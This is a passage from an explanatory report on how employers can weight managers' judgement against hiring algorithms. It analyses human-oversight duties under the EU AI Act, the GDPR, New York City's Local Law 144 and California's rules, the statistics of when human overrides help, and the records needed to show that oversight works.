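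**The cap.** Of the three rules, the cap has the best evidence that people will accept it. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use a model that they could change slightly. How much accuracy is lost depends on the size of the cap. The following figures use the validities from the earlier worked example (.44 for the algorithm, .28 for the manager and an overlap of .50). They assume that the two sets of predictions are equally spread and that the manager would replace every prediction with their own if the rule allowed it. A cap of a quarter of a standard deviation leaves validity at .44, a cap of half a standard deviation lowers it to .42, and a cap of a full standard deviation lowers it to .36. An employer should therefore set the cap relative to the spread of the algorithm's predictions, because 0.2 points may be a lot if most applicants score between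 3 and 3.5.

**The fixed weight.** Basing the weight on each manager's record seems fairer than giving everyone the same share, but individual records are too short. Suppose a manager has rated 20 people whose performance the employer now knows, and the ratings had a validity of .48, well above the average of .28. Put directly into the formula for the best own weight, .48 gives a weight of .57. But with 20 people, a validity has a standard error of about .21. If managers' true validities differ by a standard deviation of only .10, most of this manager's lead is probably luck. The usual correction moves the estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability:

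.28 + [.10² / (.10² + .21²)] × (.48 − .28) = .32

The best weight for a manager's own judgement is then about .26, close to the .17 for an average manager. An employer would do almost as well by giving all its managers the same modest weight, and it would not have to explain to one manager why a colleague's opinion counts for more. It is unknown how managers would react to a fixed weight of any size.

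**Recording the manager's rating first**, before the manager sees the algorithm's output, preserves information that the other procedures lose. The employer can see what the manager thought without the algorithm, how much the manager then changed the rating, and eventually whether the first or the final rating was more accurate. The experiment by Langer and colleagues on the timing of automated rankings suggests that people may also like this procedure.

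At ten minutes per applicant, a manager needs about 33 hours to rate 200 applicants, and can't use the algorithm to shorten the list beforehand. The employer could ask for first ratings of only a random sample, which would be enough to monitor managers but would not give every applicant a human assessment.

Recording a rating first also gives up any benefit from anchoring on the algorithm's prediction. The better order depends on whether the manager or a formula combines the two predictions. If the manager combines them, seeing a good prediction first may keep the manager closer to it. If a formula combines them, the manager should rate first so that the rating stays independent of the algorithm. The formula can then give that rating a fixed weight, and the manager does not need to revise it.

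Now suppose the manager rated applicant 5 at 2.5 because a former employer confirmed a dismissal for fraud. Applicant 5 still ranks first under both the cap and the fixed weight, and only a manager who keeps the final say can prevent the appointment. An employer who adopts a cap or a fixed weight therefore needs a separate way to stop an appointment because of a documented fact. If the manager has to write down the fact and a second person has to confirm it, a hesitant interview answer is less likely to be accepted as grounds for an exception.

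Combining a fixed weight with a cap on changes can give the manager more influence than the employer intended. At an own weight of .20, applicant 5 scores 3.9 and applicant 1 scores 3.6. If the manager may then change each score by up to 0.2 points, applicant 5 can fall to 3.7 and applicant 1 can rise to 3.8. Applicant 1 could not win under either rule alone, but can win when they are combined because the manager's lukewarm impression of applicant 5 counts twice, first in the weighted score and again in the change.

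## What the human share means for oversight

Giving a manager's judgement a fixed weight lets the manager have some influence on every applicant's assessment, but not stop a particular mistake. Laws on automated hiring focus more on the power to stop mistakes. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person monitor, correct or stop an automated system's decisions. A manager may have all these powers and never use them, so the right to intervene does not show how much weight human judgement gets in practice.

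### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that employers use to filter applications or evaluate candidates. A tool that does only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt from this classification, but not if it profiles people, which includes predicting an applicant's performance from personal data.

Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

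- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The list sets no minimum weight for the overseer's judgement. A manager could study every recommendation, follow all of them and still satisfy the article. Fixing the manager's weight at .20 with no exceptions probably would not satisfy it, because the manager could not override the result for a particular applicant. The article does not require a second person for hiring decisions. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone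 acts on it.

Article 14 does not expressly require evidence that the overseer improves anything either. A court might read such a requirement into the word "effectively", since oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The duty on automation bias is weaker, because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the problem. In the Austrian dashboard experiment, a warning made people check more files without significantly improving their choices. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper from 2025, examines how difficult this duty is to enforce and argues that the law focuses on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

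An employer who uses the system is a "deployer" and has separate duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is making, or helping to make, decisions about them.

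"Support" may turn out to be the hardest of these requirements to meet. A recruiter with 400 files to review in an afternoon may have the authority to override every score but no time to find out which are wrong. However, Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own staff and does not specify a workload or a minimum time per applicant.

None of these high-risk duties applies to hiring yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other uses in the same annex. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the duties would have begun to apply.

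Systems already on the market before the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore use an unchanged screening tool from 2026 for years without meeting these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The European Union also softened a general duty that already applies. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

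More detailed guidance may fill some of the gaps. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own *Human oversight guideline*, which refers to the Act's June 2024 text.

Many of the formulas in the hiring experiments would probably fall outside the AI Act. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and a weighted sum whose weights a manager chose seems to be such a system. A regression fitted to past applicants is harder to classify.

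### When a score counts as a decision

EU data protection law makes no such distinction between formulas and AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble lists "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where an employer relies on contractual necessity or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

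Human involvement can therefore take a decision out of Article 22, and the applicant then loses those rights. To stop employers and others from exploiting this, European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) made token involvement even riskier. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and the general method but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

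The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the applicant would get no proper explanation. The agency could refuse to give one because it had not made the decision, and the lender generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

Hiring often involves the same three parties, with a software supplier in place of the credit agency and an employer in place of the bank. The Court ruled only on credit scores, so extending the judgment to hiring is an inference, but the preamble's example makes it plausible.

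Much depends on how strongly the employer draws on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relies on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* similarly takes the ruling to mean that human involvement did not help the banks because their staff nearly always followed the score. On this reading, the weight people give their own judgement in practice is what counts.

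When an employer rejects most applicants, a high rate of agreement with a tool is poor evidence of how much weight managers give their own judgement. Suppose a tool and a manager each choose the best 10%, and their predictions correlate .50, as in the earlier worked example. A manager who had never seen the tool's scores would still reject about 92% of the applicants the tool rejected, but would choose only about 32% of those it chose. Agreement on whom to choose is therefore better evidence. If managers accept nearly all of a tool's choices, they are probably following it.

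The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 to make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, which opposes the plan. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure.

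The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament also adopts a position, so the existing article still applies.

### New York City and California

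New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. The city's rules define that phrase partly by how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

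In the earlier example, the person's own judgement has a weight of .20 and the algorithm has .80, which clearly brings the tool under the law. Another employer might give the score a weight of .30 and two managers' ratings .35 each, so that the score has the smallest nominal weight. But if the managers' ratings vary only half as much as the scores, the score's effective weight is .30 / (.30 + .175 + .175), or 46%, against 27% for each manager. The definition does not specify whether the nominal or the effective weight counts.

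Employers covered by the law must use a tool that has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares the tool's results for people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but does not test whether a manager corrects its mistakes. The law does not require a human overseer, and giving human judgement more weight can take an employer outside its scope.

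That may help explain why so few employers have published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

California has two sets of rules. One is the Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to automated tools, including those that only help a person decide. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and tests for bias can be considered in a dispute. The regulations do not require a human overseer.

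California's privacy agency adopted separate regulations in September 2025. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with duties to notify people, explain the technology and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid these duties, a business needs a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

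| Rules | Minimum human share | Power to intervene | Evidence that the person improves decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None | Required, including power to override | Not expressly required |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None stated, but a token role is not enough | Applicants can demand human intervention in some permitted automated decisions | Not required |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | None, but the score's weight affects whether the law applies | Not required | Not required, though the tool needs a bias audit |
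| California, employment regulations | None | Not required | Not required, though tests for bias can count in a dispute |
| California, privacy regulations | None | Needed to stay outside the rules | Not required |

The GDPR, New York City's law and California's privacy regulations all give employers a reason to add a person to the process, because doing so can release them from other duties. The AI Act's duty to inform applicants avoids this problem, since employers must tell them about a high-risk system even if it only assists a human decision-maker.

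### Why averaging is not oversight

A person's judgement can be part of every prediction and still fail to correct a serious mistake. Let eH be the error in the person's prediction and eA the error in the algorithm's. The error in a mix with own weight w is

w·eH + (1 − w)·eA

Suppose a screening tool misreads "ten years" as "ten months" and predicts an applicant's performance 2 standard deviations too low. Even if the manager's prediction is exactly right, an own weight of .30 leaves the mixed prediction 1.4 standard deviations too low. For every other applicant, 30% of the manager's own error enters the prediction. The mix can still be more accurate on average, but it corrects large errors poorly.

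If the tool predicts 0 for an applicant who should have received a 2, and the cutoff is 1.3, the tool's prediction leads to a rejection. A manager who predicts 2 would have to give their own prediction a weight above .65 for the combined score to pass the cutoff. In the earlier worked example, using that weight for every applicant would lower validity from .44 to .38. An overseer who changes only this prediction corrects the whole error without affecting the other applicants' scores.

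### When overriding helps

An overseer who overrides a tool selectively needs to find the wrong predictions without overturning too many sound ones. Suppose 10 of a tool's 100 predictions are seriously wrong. If the overseer flags 60% of those and 20% of the rest, and replaces every prediction they flag, they correct 6 serious errors and overturn 18 sound predictions.

The overseer's own judgement has a weight of 1 for the 24 flagged applicants and 0 for the other 76, so the human share is .24. Someone who picked 24 applicants at random would have the same share but would, on average, correct only 2.4 errors and overturn 21.6 sound predictions. The human share therefore cannot be used to measure the quality of oversight.

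To state the condition generally, let p be the share of predictions that are seriously wrong, h the share of those that the overseer flags, and f the share of sound predictions that they flag. Let B be the average benefit of correcting a serious error and C the average cost of overturning a sound prediction. Overriding helps if

p·h·B > (1 − p)·f·C

In the example, 6B has to exceed 18C, so the benefit of a correction has to be more than three times the harm of a mistaken override. If the benefit and harm are equal, an overseer who finds 60% of the errors must flag fewer than about 7% of the sound predictions. The next table keeps the overseer's rates at 60% and 20% and varies the quality of the tool.

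| Seriously wrong predictions per 100 | Errors corrected | Sound predictions overturned | Overriding helps if a correction is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 16.3 mistaken overrides |
| 10 | 6 | 18 | 3 mistaken overrides |
| 30 | 18 | 14 | 0.8 mistaken overrides |
| 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.3 mistaken overrides |

A person who is a useful check on a bad tool can do harm when overseeing a good one, so an employer that switches to a better tool can't assume that its old form of oversight still works.

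The overseer can also wait for stronger grounds before intervening. Flagging 5% of sound predictions instead of 20% would reduce the share of errors they find from 60% to about 29%, assuming their suspicions follow bell curves and they remain just as good at telling wrong predictions from sound ones. Per 100 applicants, they would correct about 3 fewer errors and make 13 or 14 fewer mistaken overrides.

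A second reviewer can prevent most of the mistaken overrides while leaving only a few more of the model's errors uncorrected. Suppose the second reviewer sees only the 24 flagged cases and confirms 90% of the 6 real errors and 20% of the 18 false alarms. Together, the two reviewers then correct 5.4 errors and overturn 3.6 sound predictions. This improvement depends on the second reviewer judging independently. If both reviewers distrust the same unusual career history, the second opinion adds little.

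### Applicants the overseer never sees

The calculation assumes that the overseer can look at every prediction. In practice, a tool may shortlist 25 of 500 applicants and show the manager only those. The manager can choose freely among the 25, but their own judgement has a weight of 0 for the other 475. If the tool wrongly rejected 19 of those 475, the manager cannot reverse any of these rejections, however carefully they work.

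Such a manager probably doesn't provide human intervention in the sense of Article 22 of the GDPR for those 475 people either, because the tool decided their cases before the manager's work began. The AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to reverse the output in any particular situation is similarly hard to meet if they don't have access to the rejected files.

An employer can give somebody that access without having them read all 475 files, because a random sample will show whether serious errors are common. If 5% of the rejections are seriously wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% are, the sample has to be about 150 for the same chance. The reviewer may still fail to recognise an error.

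A random sample covers the whole list, which matters because a tool that misreads a diploma may put a strong applicant anywhere in it, including at the bottom. Small errors just below the cutoff can change who gets through, but reading only the files there would miss strong applicants placed further down.

### Green's critique and the case for oversight

The best-known case against relying on human overseers is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies give governments an excuse to use flawed algorithms, and they shift responsibility from the institutions that chose an algorithm to the staff who operate it.

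Under Green's proposal for institutional oversight, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. Its plan would then need democratic approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents this shift from human to institutional oversight as a promising approach for the AI Act. Green wrote about governments, and a private employer has no electorate to approve its screening tool, but it could still have to justify the tool to a regulator or workers' representatives.

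His first objection largely fits the evidence on hiring. Recruiters often follow wrong recommendations, and managers who override a useful job test tend to make worse hires. But employers may want oversight for reasons besides making more accurate predictions about each applicant.

Keeping a named manager responsible for a hiring decision provides accountability, because a rejected applicant can ask the manager to explain it and a court can ask whether the manager behaved reasonably. This is valuable even if the manager predicts no better than the tool. But blaming the manager for the tool is unfair if they had neither the time nor the information to check it, which is Green's second objection.

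Letting applicants contest decisions could also make oversight more accurate, because people who object often bring new information. Suppose 40% of contested predictions are seriously wrong, compared with 10% of all predictions. If the overseer still corrects 60% of errors and overturns 20% of sound predictions, 100 contested cases would produce 24 corrections and 12 mistaken overrides. Reviewing everybody did more harm than good, but reviewing only contested cases would have a net benefit if the benefit of a correction is more than half the harm of a mistaken override. The 40% is an assumption. Applicants can also object only if they know that a tool assessed them and what it took into account.

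Overseers can also find faults in the data. If a tool fails to recognise a foreign degree, the first overseer to notice can have the fault corrected for every later applicant. The benefit B then covers hundreds of predictions, which can justify many fruitless checks. The overseer has to report the fault to someone who can repair the tool, because changing one applicant's score doesn't help later applicants.

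Discrimination is harder to detect in single decisions than across many applicants. If a tool passes 30% of one group and 20% of another, each rejection may look reasonable. An employer needs about 290 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size statistically. A manager cannot detect it from a shortlist of 25, but an analyst with the complete records might.

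### Experiments on overseers and discrimination

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair.

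Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, their decisions were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

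If overseers flag wrong and sound predictions at the same rate, h equals f and the condition for helpful overrides becomes p·B > (1 − p)·C. Overriding some of the predictions then helps only if replacing all of them would help too. The overseers' choice of which predictions to override adds nothing, so the employer would do better either to keep all the tool's predictions or to stop using it.

The result agrees with the University of Washington experiment, in which people largely went along with a severely biased AI. The Danish recruiters studied by Kaya and Bogers did improve on the gender balance of their AI's top recommendations, but they could also search the whole database without seeing candidates' gender. This way of working may have improved the balance without the recruiters noticing any bias in the tool.

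### What an employer would have to record

Few employers could currently show that their overseers improve decisions. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. The chart shows who is responsible, but not what that person saw, how often they intervened or whether they were right.

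| Record | What the employer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The tool's version, input data and score for every applicant, including those rejected | Whether errors or group differences arise in the tool |
| The overseer's own rating, made before seeing the score, for at least a random sample | How far the score changes the overseer's judgement |
| The files the overseer opened and the time spent on them | Whether a real review was possible |
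| Each override, with the fact that justified it and the name of whoever confirmed it | Whether similar facts lead to similar decisions |
| Later job performance of everyone hired | Whether applicants hired through an override did well |
| Results of tests with known errors | How many errors the overseer finds and how many sound predictions they flag |

The tests are the quickest way to estimate h and f. An employer could add 100 invented applications to an overseer's ordinary work, 50 of them with planted errors, such as a misread qualification. If the overseer flags 30 of the 50 with errors and 10 of the 50 without, the estimates are 60% for h and 20% for f, with margins of about 14 and 11 percentage points. Combining several overseers' results would give a more precise average. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the employer should base them on errors that have actually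 occurred.

To apply the condition, the employer also needs to know p, the share of real predictions that are seriously wrong. It can find misread data by checking a random sample of the tool's inputs against applicants' documents, but it needs performance data to find out whether the formula is any good.

Performance data accumulate slowly. If people hired through an override perform 0.3 standard deviations better than comparable people hired on the tool's recommendation, the employer needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large employer could collect that many over several years, and smaller ones might pool their records through the supplier. The comparison also omits people whom the overseer rejected against the tool's advice, unless the employer hires a few of them at random.

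The AI Act requires employers to keep logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for this purpose if the first performance review takes place after a year. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, the period must also suit the system's intended purpose, which may justify keeping the logs longer. Data protection law, however, limits how long an employer can hold personal data. The employer therefore has to decide how long to keep the logs, and why, before anyone applies.

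Checking for discrimination may require data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The European Union's legal basis for processing such data to detect and correct bias previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers deployers, so employers may exceptionally process the data if this is strictly necessary and they meet the same safeguards. They should analyse the tool's scores and the final decisions separately. If two groups pass at equal rates based on the scores but not in the final decisions, the overseers introduced the difference.
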